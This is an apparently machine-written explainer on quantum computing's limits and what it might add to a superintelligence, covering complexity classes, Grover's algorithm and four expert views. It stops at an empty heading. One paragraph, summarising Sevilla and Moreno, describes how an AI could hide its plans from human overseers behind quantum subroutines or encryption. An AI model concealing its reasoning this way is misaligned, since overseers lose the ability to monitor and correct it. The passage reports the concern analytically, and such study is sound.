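# What quantum computers could and could not add to a superintelligence's problem solving

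## How a quantum computer works and how its power is measured

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum states, such as the energy levels of a trapped ion, instead of the ordinary bits of a "classical" computer. Yuri Manin, Richard Feynman and Paul Benioff suggested such machines in the early 1980s. The field stayed small until 1994, when Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large integers that is far faster than any published classical one. His result drew attention because the security of much of the world's encrypted traffic depends on factoring being difficult. For most other problems the known gain is much smaller, and for some there is provably almost none.

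A superintelligence, meaning a reasoner far better than any human at finding methods, would still have to run its methods on a physical machine, and theorems about what machines can compute would apply to it as they apply to people. How much a quantum computer would help it therefore depends on the problem. Judging this for a given problem requires some understanding of how a quantum computer works and how computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems.

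### Qubits, gates and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Physicists write its state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The squared sizes of α and β are the probabilities of finding 0 or 1 when someone measures the qubit, so they add up to 1. Measurement leaves the qubit in the state that was found and erases the old amplitudes. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. A state with more than one nonzero amplitude is a superposition. A superposition of 300 qubits can have more nonzero amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

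Describing the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, but this alone does not make a quantum computer powerful. In his lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019, still updated), de Wolf compares quantum states with ordinary probability distributions. Describing n coins whose tosses may depend on one another in any way also takes 2ⁿ numbers. But probabilities are never negative, so they can only add up, while amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel. Every quantum speedup relies on this cancelling, which is called interference.

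A quantum program is a sequence of gates, each of which changes the amplitudes of one, two or three qubits. Gates are reversible. They are also linear, so a gate acts on each part of a superposition separately and the results add. The Hadamard gate is the most useful one for seeing interference. It turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to |0⟩ and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice before measuring produces two contributions to |1⟩, +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, and two contributions to |0⟩, both +1/2, which add to 1. The outcome is therefore always 0, whereas tossing a coin twice still gives a random result.

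Another gate, the Toffoli gate, flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1. Toffoli gates alone can carry out any classical computation, and adding Hadamard gates makes any quantum computation possible. This description assumes ideal qubits, but physical qubits, the units of hardware, are noisy. Error correction would have to encode each reliable unit, called a logical qubit, in many physical ones. The overhead is large partly because, as the online textbook chapter *Quantum Computational Complexity* explains, no one can detect errors by copying an unknown quantum state and comparing the copies.

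### Why holding every answer does not reveal the right one

Popular articles often wrongly describe quantum computers as machines that try every possible answer at once. In *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, Aaronson (2008) considers what such a machine could do. It could check every proof of Goldbach's conjecture up to a million symbols long and output a correct one if it existed. It could then replace mathematicians through exhaustive search, without needing intelligence. An example with two qubits is enough to show why the popular description is wrong.

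Suppose a lock has four settings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and only 10 opens it. A checking routine can test any setting. Start with two qubits in the state 00 and apply a Hadamard gate to each:

½ (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)

Now run the checking routine once on this superposition, in a form that flips the sign of any setting that opens the lock:

½ (|00⟩ + |01⟩ − |10⟩ + |11⟩)

One run of the routine has in a sense tested all four settings, and the resulting state depends on which one is right. But every amplitude is still 1/2 or −1/2, and both square to 1/4, so measuring gives a random setting, as a blind guess would. If the routine instead stored its result in a third qubit, a measurement would give a random setting and the result for that setting only, which is no better.

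Interference might make the minus sign detectable, but applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit again is not enough. This gives ½ (|00⟩ − |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩), in which each outcome still has probability 1/4.

The same gates do work on a different puzzle. This time a box hides a two-bit string, and for each two-bit input it returns 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in the places where the hidden string has a 1. If the hidden string is 10, the box returns 1 for the inputs 10 and 11. Run on the superposition, it produces

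½ (|00⟩ + |01⟩ − |10⟩ − |11⟩)

and a second round of Hadamard gates turns this into |10⟩ exactly. The contributions to the other three outcomes cancel completely, and those to 10 all agree, so a measurement gives the hidden string with certainty after one use of the box. A classical computer needs two uses, since each gives it one bit. With n bits the comparison is one use against n. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani devised this problem in the early days of the field.

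The puzzles differ in their patterns of signs. The box's rule guarantees a pattern that Hadamard gates can undo, but nothing guarantees such a pattern for the lock. The gates in Grover's search algorithm work better on the lock. They open this small one after a single check, but a lock with N settings takes about √N checks. Designing a quantum algorithm means making wrong answers cancel without knowing in advance which ones are wrong, and for most problems nobody knows how to do that well.

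### Polynomial and exponential time

Computer scientists compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if they grow like 2ⁿ. At n = 100 and a billion steps per second, an n³ algorithm finishes in a thousandth of a second and a 2ⁿ algorithm in about 40 trillion years. Researchers call polynomial-time algorithms "efficient". The label works surprisingly well in practice, though it would be misleading for an algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps.

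A problem, in this usage, is an infinite family of questions, such as "is this number prime?" for every number. The choice of ordinary computer or programming language doesn't affect whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, because one ordinary computer can simulate another with only modest overhead. Quantum computers attract so much interest because they appear to be the exception.

A problem can easily seem to need exponential time when it doesn't. Aaronson gives the example of pairing off a thousand men and women, given a list of who would marry whom. Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time method in 1965, but to someone who doesn't know it, trying every pairing can look like the only option, and that would take far too long.

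### The main complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources. In the table, "classical" means an ordinary computer, and every problem has a yes-or-no answer.

| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A classical computer solves it in polynomial time | Can these people all pair off acceptably? |
| BPP | A classical computer that tosses coins solves it in polynomial time, with error probability at most 1/3 | Is this number prime? |
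| NP | A classical computer can check a proposed solution to any "yes" case in polynomial time | Can three colours fill this map so that no neighbours match? |
| BQP | A quantum computer solves it in polynomial time, with error probability at most 1/3 | Does this number have a prime factor of at least k, other than itself? |
| QMA | A quantum computer can check a proposed solution, itself a quantum state, in polynomial time | Is this system's lowest possible energy below a given value? |
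| PSPACE | A classical computer solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win from this position in the board game Hex? |

The error probability of 1/3 is a convention, since running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer reduces the error very quickly. The primality example also shows why most researchers believe that P and BPP are the same class. The fast tests of the 1970s used randomness, and Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena later found a fast test that doesn't need it.

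NP contains many problems that people want to solve. Lance Fortnow's example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but finding one seems to require a vast search. An efficient method for any of the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete problems, would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open on 3 December 2026.

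QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, and the energy problem in the table is among the hardest problems in QMA, as NP-complete problems are in NP. In its precise version, the task is to decide whether a system's lowest energy is below one threshold or above a slightly higher one, given a promise that one of these is true. The proposed solution is the lowest-energy state itself, which a quantum computer checks by measuring its energy. So a state may be hard to produce even for a quantum computer that could easily check it.

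### What mathematicians have proved about quantum power

The known relations between the classes form a chain:

P ⊆ BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ PP ⊆ PSPACE

The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the class on its left is also in the class on its right. The new class, PP, contains the problems that a coin-tossing classical computer can answer correctly in polynomial time with probability above 1/2. The margin above 1/2 can be so small that detecting it would take exponentially many repetitions, so PP does not describe a method one could use in practice. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible true/false assignments to a logical formula's variables satisfy the formula.

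BQP contains BPP because a quantum computer can run any classical program, including a randomized one, with modest overhead. Toffoli gates perform the classical logic, and a Hadamard gate followed by a measurement produces a random bit.

The upper limits on BQP come from simulating a quantum computer on a classical one. De Wolf, following a proof by Bernstein and Vazirani, explains that the classical machine does not have to keep track of all the amplitudes, which Feynman had argued made the simulation impossible. In a quantum program made of Hadamard and Toffoli gates, a path is a choice of one definite string of bits after each gate. The gates attach a simple number to each step of a path, and these numbers are multiplied together. The amplitude of an outcome is the sum of these products over all paths that lead to it. A classical computer can work through the paths one at a time, storing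 only the current path and a running total. This takes little memory but a great deal of time, since a program with T gates on S qubits has about 2 to the power S(T − 1) paths.

Every path in such a program contributes zero, or plus or minus one fixed amount, so whether the quantum computer probably answers "yes" depends on which of two enormous counts is larger. PP is the class for comparing such counts, so it contains BQP. Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang proved this containment, and *Complexity limitations on quantum computation*, by Fortnow and John Rogers, strengthens it by showing that a PP machine could solve no additional problems if it had free access to a quantum computer. PP is inside PSPACE because a machine can go through a PP computation's coin-toss sequences one at a time and reuse its memory. The survey *Quantum NP* places QMA between BQP and PP.

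Quantum hardware can change the time and other resources needed to solve a problem, but it does not change which problems are computable. A classical machine can reproduce anything a quantum machine does, given exponential time. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and a quantum computer cannot do so either.

The field's central belief, that quantum computers can efficiently solve some yes-or-no problems that classical ones cannot (BQP is larger than BPP), is unproven. De Wolf points out why a proof would be hard: since BQP lies inside PSPACE, it would also show that P and PSPACE differ, which has been a major open problem since the 1960s. Factoring is thought to be an example mostly because many able people have failed to find a fast classical method. Their failure is decent evidence about what people can find, but weaker evidence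 about what a superintelligence could find.

### Counting queries instead of steps

Researchers can prove much more if they count only one kind of step. In the query model, the input is stored in a black box, or oracle. An algorithm can look up the value at any address, and a quantum algorithm can look up a superposition of addresses. Each look-up is one query, and none of the algorithm's other steps are counted. The lock and the hidden string were both problems of this type.

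Such proofs are possible because an algorithm that makes few queries can depend on its input in only limited ways. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls a 1998 theorem by Robert Beals and colleagues that if a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the input. Researchers can therefore prove that a task needs many queries by showing that no low-degree polynomial behaves as the task requires, without considering the algorithms one by one.

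Daniel Simon used the model to prove an exponential gap between quantum and classical computers. In his problem, a box gives every n-bit string a label, and two different strings share a label exactly when they differ by a hidden pattern of flipped bits. A quantum computer finds the pattern with about n queries, while a classical computer needs about the square root of 2ⁿ, even if it uses randomness and is allowed occasional errors. For n = 100, that is roughly a hundred queries compared with a quadrillion.

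This does not prove that quantum computers run exponentially faster, because problems outside the model rarely come as a sealed box. A classical algorithm may be able to inspect the program, the formula or the number to be factored, and find a shortcut that the query count does not rule out. Limits on quantum computers need the same caution. If the lock's checking routine tests a logical formula, a query limit applies to every method that only runs the routine on different settings, but not to a method that reads the formula and works out which settings could satisfy it. A superintelligence would certainly try the second kind of method.

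In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Claude model, proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about black-box inputs, quantum computers save at most a polynomial factor in queries on most inputs. Aaronson said the theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose key step uses a periodic input rather than a random one, or the simulation of physics and chemistry, which generally involves no black box.

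### Better algorithms and better hardware

A superintelligence might have better algorithms than people do, better hardware, or both. A better algorithm reaches the answer in fewer steps on the same machine, while better hardware usually makes each step faster. Faster steps help little when the number of steps grows exponentially. If a problem with input size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs only about ten units larger in the same time. Quantum hardware is unusual because it offers new kinds of step, so that for some problems the number of steps grows more slowly. Even a superintelligence would need an algorithm that makes the wrong answers cancel to get this benefit, because without one the quantum computer's output would be random.

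Matrix multiplication shows how much better algorithms can reduce the work a problem takes, and that there is a limit to the reduction. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ arithmetic operations. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it can be reduced to 9/4. For n = 10,000, an exponent of 9/4 means a billion operations instead of the schoolbook method's trillion, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that no algorithm can achieve a smaller exponent.

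A theorem of this sort is a lower bound that covers every algorithm in a stated model of computation, including those nobody has thought of yet. It would therefore cover any algorithm a superintelligence devised for multiplying matrices in that model. A superintelligence might find the best method sooner or reduce the constant factors, but the exponent would stay at 9/4.

Quantum computers also have lower bounds on the number of gates they need, and a simple one comes from counting. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different yes-or-no functions of n bits. Each quantum circuit computes at most one of them, and the number of circuits with C gates is far smaller than the number of functions unless C is enormous. De Wolf shows that almost all functions therefore need at least about 2ⁿ/n gates, whoever designs the circuits. The theorem does not identify any particular hard function, though, and a typical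 one is a patternless list of answers that nobody would want to compute. The result rules out a quantum speedup for everything, but we can learn little from it about the problems people actually have.

A reasoner that meets a lower bound can still look for a way around it, such as accepting an approximate answer, exploiting some special form in its inputs, or using a different kind of machine. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a second pair of matching upper and lower bounds, for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of N numbers into its frequencies. About N√(log N) operations are enough, and no classical circuit built from linear operations can use substantially fewer. A quantum computer can apply a Fourier transform to its N amplitudes with about (log N)² gates, but a measurement does not read out the N resulting numbers. Simon's problem is a clearer example, because a quantum computer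 beats a proved classical limit and outputs the whole answer.

When no lower bound has been proved for a problem, calling it "hard" means only that no one has found a fast method. Many researchers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that an NP-complete problem called 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic have now refuted it. Factoring has not been proved hard for classical computers either. If a superintelligence found a fast classical algorithm for factoring, Shor's algorithm would lose its advantage, and the superintelligence would not need a quantum computer, at least for that problem.

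## Four views of what quantum hardware would add

Researchers who accept the same theorems about quantum computers still disagree about how useful the machines would be. Some expect very large gains on a few kinds of problem and little elsewhere. Others think many speedups remain undiscovered. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suspects that classical computers with good AI can do much of what people want quantum computers for. The mathematician Gil Kalai doubts that anyone can build a useful quantum computer. Some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

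### Large gains on a few structured problems

Scott Aaronson and others expect most large gains to come from problems with a pattern that makes the wrong answers cancel. Factoring has such a pattern because it reduces to finding the interval at which a sequence repeats. Simulating a molecule works for a different reason, which is that the computer obeys the same quantum laws as the molecule. For most other problems, the best known speedup is quadratic, from N steps to about √N.

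The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, which limits the quantum advantage on yes-or-no questions about most black-box inputs, fits this view. Aaronson remarks that it excludes speedups most experts never believed in. But he also cites Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry, who showed in 2022 that even a completely random black box allows an exponential quantum speedup if the task is to find a solution instead of answering yes or no. So "structure" has to mean more than an obvious regularity in the input.

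Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who are hopeful about applications. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025) describes what Google's quantum computing team has learned from looking for uses. The team says that starting with a customer's hardest problem and trying to invent a quantum algorithm for it rarely works, because speedups need exceptional mathematical structure. They recommend starting with a known speedup and looking for a problem that fits it, though there may not be a useful one. The paper that introduced the best-known quantum algorithm for linear equations has more than 4,000 citations, yet the team knows of no promising real-world use where the algorithm gives more than a quadratic speedup. The team also expects that quadratic speedups will probably not give a practical advantage in the next two decades, so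 for some time a quantum computer might add almost nothing outside the favoured problems.

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, apply a similar view to AI. They treat a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator", which makes some computations faster but gives no new insight into what to compute. Known algorithms that were too slow would suddenly become practical, which they call a "compute overhang". They base their view on past cases, in which quantum computing had helped solve problems already stated precisely but, as far as they knew, had never helped anyone make a vague problem precise. They thought AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was still vague, so they expected little help there. They expected just as little help with new ideas for making AI more capable.

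A quantum computer would probably run most programs more slowly than a classical one, because its basic operations are slower and error correction adds overhead, so the word "accelerator" is a bit misleading. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to do most of its thinking on classical hardware and send only suitable subproblems to a quantum machine. Sevilla and Moreno leave open whether advanced AI will work this way or run as a fully quantum agent.

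They do see one complication for human overseers. Measuring a quantum computation disturbs it, so people monitoring an AI system could see only what went into its quantum subroutines and what came out. An AI could also hide its plans by encrypting them on ordinary hardware, but needless encryption would look more suspicious than a quantum computation, which has an innocent explanation.

### Speedups that people have not found

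Peter Shor, like many others, expected more important algorithms to follow his factoring method soon, but few did. By 2003, when he published *Why Haven't More Quantum Algorithms Been Found?*, every quantum algorithm with a substantial speedup belonged to one of three classes. The first class uses the Fourier transform to find periods, as Shor's algorithm does, the second consists of Grover's search algorithm and its extensions, and the third simulates quantum physics. Shor wrote that when people asked him why there were so few, he usually said he didn't know but could think of two possible reasons. He had suggested both in his lecture notes, *Introduction to Quantum Algorithms* (2000).

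One reason is that people have poor intuition for interference. It has no counterpart in classical computer science, and most computer scientists had little practice reasoning about it. Physicists took decades to develop many of their techniques for quantum mechanics, while computer scientists had been thinking about it for barely ten years. Shor thought it quite likely that several significant techniques were still undiscovered.

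The other reason is that there may not be much to find. A superpolynomial speedup, meaning one larger than any fixed power, is impossible for a problem that a classical computer already solves in polynomial time, and Shor thought an efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems unlikely. That leaves the problems in between. Few well-studied problems seem to lie there, he argued, because classical researchers had already classified most of them as "easy" or "NP-complete."

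Shor named two candidate problems that had resisted attempts to find a fast quantum algorithm. One was graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. László Babai later found a classical algorithm for it that takes only quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential, so a quantum computer has less to gain. The other was finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Quantum methods for this problem have advanced, at least for lattices with extra algebraic symmetry. AI systems found a new quantum algorithm for those lattices in late 2026.

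Shor believed that both explanations were partly true. A superintelligence might overcome the limits of human intuition, but it couldn't find speedups that don't exist. Human researchers' failures don't easily distinguish the two explanations, since people would find few algorithms in either case.

Later discoveries offer some support for each explanation. Babbush and colleagues list fifteen results, including factoring, that meet a fairly demanding standard. Someone must be able to generate a huge supply of concrete problems on which the quantum speedup is typically better than quadratic, and a classical or quantum computer must be able to check the answers. For five of the fifteen, the speedup is a fixed power, such as cubic or quartic. The list is short after three decades, but it includes methods unknown in 2003. One of them, decoded quantum interferometry, uses interference to turn an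 optimization problem into the task of correcting errors in a code.

Some researchers at Google are optimistic. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), Caltech physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum laboratory, count at least seventy quantum algorithms with scaling advantages and expect many more. The count includes algorithms with modest gains, so it is weak evidence on its own. Babbush and colleagues give a more specific reason for optimism, the small number of people looking for new algorithms. They say the share of quantum researchers working on some foundational questions about algorithms has fallen as the field has grown, partly because academic and industrial incentives favour safer projects.

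Another reason is that some useful algorithms may have no proof that they work well. Babbush and colleagues observe that people learned how well classical neural networks work largely by running them. Classical computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs, so comparable quantum methods may go undiscovered until large quantum computers exist. A superintelligence without a quantum computer would also have this difficulty, though it could avoid part of it by proving that a program works.

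AI agents have begun to do this. In late 2025 Babbush and colleagues wrote that AI was not yet broadly capable of the creative leaps that most new quantum algorithms require. About a year later Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, reported that teams of Gemini 4 agents had designed more efficient quantum programs and proved them correct in Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. The agents cut the resources needed for one fusion-related simulation by a factor of about twelve and found a new interference mechanism for locating several items with parallel queries. These are constant-factor savings rather than new superpolynomial speedups, but they weaken the idea that finding new quantum methods requires human insight.

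### Classical computers with good AI

Hassabis's doubts begin with AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It uses a neural network on classical hardware, even though proteins are quantum systems and one might expect predicting their shapes to require a quantum simulation. In a talk reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* (2025), Hassabis conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature".

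He explains his reasoning in a conversation with his colleague James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). An average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try. But natural things that last, from cells to mountains, have stable structures, and Hassabis thinks a network can learn the regularities in them. The network does an enormous amount of work during training and compresses what it learns into a form that is quick to use. For a new protein, it then considers only the small fraction of plausible shapes. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, narrowed its search among roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions in much the same way.

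The conjecture is too strong if taken literally. Computers are physical objects that generate encrypted messages, and if the encryption is good, no efficient learning algorithm can find the pattern in the messages. A more plausible version covers only systems that nature has shaped and kept stable, which seem to be what Hassabis mainly has in mind. He also accepts that some problems may be intractable without something like a quantum computer.

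AlphaFold is weaker evidence than it appears, because it learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had determined over several decades in the lab. They had measured the results of quantum physics, so nobody had to compute them. AlphaFold shows that a classical network can generalize from good data about quantum systems, but not that classical computers can produce such data where nobody can do the experiments. Spiropulu and Neven give the example of an electron plasma slowing down a fast alpha particle inside a fusion reactor, where the conditions resemble those in Jupiter's core and last for a few billionths of a second at most. They estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A network would have little to learn from unless a quantum computer, or a much better classical method, supplied the examples.

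Spiropulu and Neven accept that classical methods can sometimes approximate certain properties of a molecule in its lowest energy state well, but they argue that simulating how quantum systems change requires quantum precision. They add that nature must have created its systems efficiently, so a quantum computer can simulate the process efficiently too. This is a good argument that quantum computers would be enough to simulate these systems, but it doesn't show that they are necessary, because a classical shortcut might exist for many of them.

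Babbush and colleagues distinguish two kinds of problem, which helps to settle how far Hassabis could be right. Some targets, such as a particular molecule or material model, involve a limited number of distinct calculations. Once a quantum computer had solved enough of them, a classical network might learn to predict the rest, and the quantum computer would no longer be needed. Other problems have exponentially many cases, and solving some reveals almost nothing about the others. Knowing the factors of a million numbers, for example, is little help in factoring the next one. The quantum advantage would probably be permanent on problems of this second kind.

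Garnet Chan, a theoretical chemist at Caltech, questions whether quantum computers have an exponential advantage for the lowest energy states of typical molecules. His doubt doesn't depend on neural networks. Ordinary classical methods keep improving, and the molecules chemists care about may have features that make them easier than the worst case. Babbush and colleagues call this a legitimate debate. They reply that real molecules are finite, so a method should be judged by whether it gives an accurate answer for a particular molecule in reasonable time, which is hard to tell from growth rates.

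### Noise that nobody can reduce enough

Kalai accepts quantum mechanics and the mathematics of Shor's algorithm, but he disputes that engineers can ever make qubits reliable enough to run it. If he is right, most of the other disagreements would not matter in practice.

Error correction works only if the error rate of the physical qubits is below a threshold. Above it, adding more physical qubits makes the encoded logical qubit less reliable instead of more. Kalai argues that small noisy devices are computationally very weak, because noise destroys the delicate parts of their output and a classical computer can approximate what is left using low-degree polynomials. He concludes that devices this primitive cannot produce the high-quality qubits that error correction needs to start with. He also expects that in highly entangled systems, whose qubits have no separate states, errors will strike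 many qubits together, which would defeat codes designed for scattered errors.

If Kalai is right, the limit is physical, so a superintelligence could not engineer its way around it. That would also support Hassabis's view, because if no natural process can protect large quantum computations from noise, classical computers may be able to simulate more of nature than physicists expect. Most experimentalists disagree with Kalai. Babbush and colleagues report that several kinds of hardware are already below the threshold, and they see growing confidence that no fundamental obstacle prevents building large machines.

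### Does superintelligence need hypercomputation?

A more philosophical question is whether quantum hardware could bring about superintelligence in the first place. Grabowska and Gunia (2024) argue in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* that it could not. People have long tied the arrival of superintelligence to growing computing power, they say, and some writers hope that quantum computers will get past the limits that classical chips are approaching. Grabowska and Gunia think this hope depends on hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory) can compute. One example is deciding whether any given program eventually stops.

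Quantum computers offer no hypercomputation, because a classical machine can reproduce any quantum computation given enough time. Proposals for hypercomputation tend to rely on something infinite, such as infinitely precise measurements. A qubit's amplitudes could in theory encode endless digits, but no one can extract more than one ordinary bit from the qubit.

But superintelligence doesn't seem to require hypercomputation. There is no good evidence that human brains compute anything a Turing machine can't, so a system could think far better than any human without hypercomputation. Hypercomputation also concerns what can be computed at all, not how fast. A Turing machine can factor a 2,048-bit number in principle, but Spiropulu and Neven estimate that a classical supercomputer would need trillions of years to do it, and a quantum computer only hours.

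Much like Aaronson, Grabowska and Gunia expect exponential speedups only in special cases. They also consider reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Quantum versions can make some decisions quadratically faster, but a faster processor doesn't shorten the time the system spends waiting for its environment to respond. They find no evidence that the human mind relies on quantum effects, and note that people are not especially good at the tasks quantum computers do well, such as factoring.

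All of this gives good reason to doubt that quantum hardware is the route to superintelligence. It doesn't settle how much the hardware would add to an existing superintelligence, which could be a lot if the task were breaking a code or simulating a reactor.

### Where the views disagree

None of the four views predicts an efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. They differ on the points below. Some entries extend a view to a question its holders have not addressed directly.

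| Disputed point | Large gains on a few structured problems | Many speedups undiscovered | Classical AI covers most uses | Noise prevents useful machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New superpolynomial speedups | A superintelligence finds few | It finds many, some using unfamiliar kinds of interference | Few of them matter for natural systems | They remain mathematics |
| Cryptography | Systems with the right hidden structure fall | Some systems designed to resist quantum attack fall too | No clear prediction, because secret keys are not natural patterns | Only classical attacks are a threat |
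| Molecules and materials | Large gains where classical methods fail | Better algorithms extend the gains to more systems | Trained networks handle most cases | Classical methods have to suffice |
| Optimization and machine learning | Mostly quadratic gains, often too small to be worth the cost | Trial and error on large machines reveals bigger ones | Training narrows the search well enough | No practical gain |
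| Hardware | Large machines are possible | Large machines are possible | They may be possible but have fewer uses | Errors grow faster than engineers can correct them |

Experiments can settle the hardware question fairly directly, by showing whether logical qubits stay reliable as machines grow. It is harder to settle whether undiscovered speedups exist. An important new algorithm would count in favour of Shor's doubts about human intuition, but a long unsuccessful search, even by a superintelligence, would not prove that there was no speedup to find. Only a lower bound could prove that, and so far most of the strong ones apply to problems in which the algorithm can query a black box but can't examine how it works.

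## Searching without clues: Grover's algorithm and its proved limit

The best-known lower bound for quantum computers concerns finding one item among N when the only way to find it is to test items, as with the lock in the first section. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) uses the example of a phone directory whose names are in random order. A classical computer has to read half the entries on average to find a name, while Grover's algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to √N. For a million names, that is roughly 800 queries instead of 500,000. The speedup is only quadratic, but it is one of the most widely applicable quantum speedups because the algorithm works wherever a computer can test a proposed solution.

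### How the algorithm finds the item

The algorithm begins by giving all N items the same amplitude, 1/√N. It then repeats two operations in rounds. The checking routine flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, and then the computer reflects every amplitude a about the mean m, changing it to 2m − a. The unmarked amplitudes are very close to the mean, so they hardly change. In the first round, the reflection lifts the marked amplitude from −1/√N to about 3/√N. The next round takes it to about 5/√N.

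With four items, one round is enough. If the lock opens at 10, the amplitudes after the check are ½, ½, −½ and ½, and their mean is ¼. Reflecting the amplitudes about this mean changes each ½ to 0 and the −½ to 1, so a measurement gives 10 with certainty.

In the first section, applying Hadamard gates after the check did not reveal the setting. The reflection begins with those same gates and adds two steps. The first flips the sign of every state except |00⟩, which gives ½ (|00⟩ + |01⟩ − |10⟩ − |11⟩), the same state that the hidden-string puzzle produced. The second applies the Hadamard gates again, which turns this state into |10⟩. The same steps perform the reflection for any number of qubits.

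A picture helps with longer lists. The unmarked items always share one amplitude, so we can draw the whole state as an arrow in a plane, with the marked item on the vertical axis and the equal mixture of unmarked items on the horizontal one. The arrow starts at a small angle θ above the horizontal, where sin θ = 1/√N. Both operations are reflections, and two reflections make a rotation, in this case by 2θ. After k rounds the probability of success is therefore

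sin²((2k + 1)θ)

For N = 4, θ is 30 degrees and one round brings the arrow to vertical. For large N, the arrow takes about (π/4)√N rounds to get there. Boyer, Brassard and colleagues derived this formula in *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (1996) and calculated that 804 rounds make success almost certain for 2²⁰ (about a million) items.

Extra rounds turn the arrow past the vertical, and twice as many bring it back down to the horizontal, where the chance of success is almost zero. If the million items include four marked ones, the arrow turns twice as far each round, and 804 rounds succeed less than once in a million attempts. Measuring partway through to check progress doesn't help, because it destroys the superposition. When the number of marked items is unknown, Boyer and colleagues choose the number of rounds at random from a range that gradually widens. For t marked items, this still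 takes only √(N/t) rounds, up to a constant factor.

### Why no quantum algorithm can do better

In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996), Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved that every quantum algorithm for this problem needs at least a fixed fraction of √N queries. In simplified form, their argument compares a box with no marked item to a box with one. An algorithm that can find the item must end in clearly different states in the two cases.

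1. Take any algorithm that makes T queries and run it on the empty box. Each query is a superposition of questions about different items. The squared amplitudes of those questions add up to at most 1, so over the whole run they add up to at most T.
2. The N items share this total, so at least one item, y, receives no more than T/N of it.
3. Now mark y and run the algorithm again. A query's result changes only in the part of the superposition that asks about y. If that part has amplitude a, the state moves by a distance of at most 2a, the distance from a to −a.
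4. Later gates cannot enlarge the difference, because quantum gates preserve lengths. At worst the T changes add up. Their sum is largest when every query asks about y with the same amplitude, 1/√N, and it then comes to 2T/√N.
5. Telling the boxes apart reliably requires a difference of some fixed size. So T must grow at least as fast as √N.

With a million items and ten queries, for instance, the final states differ by at most 0.02, and no measurement can distinguish them reliably.

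The proof assumes nothing about what the algorithm does between queries, so the limit holds for any gates a superintelligence might choose. Zalka then showed, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, that the constant factor cannot be improved either, because for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's algorithm gives the highest probability of success that quantum mechanics allows. Stopping early and starting again after a failure can still reduce the average number of queries by about 12 percent.

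The square root arises because probability is the square of an amplitude's magnitude. After k classical tests, the chance of success is k/N. In the early rounds of Grover's algorithm, the marked amplitude grows by about 2/√N per round, so after k rounds the chance of success is about 4k²/N. Interference therefore makes the chance grow in proportion to k² instead of k, and the theorem rules out faster growth.

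### Speeding up any method of guessing

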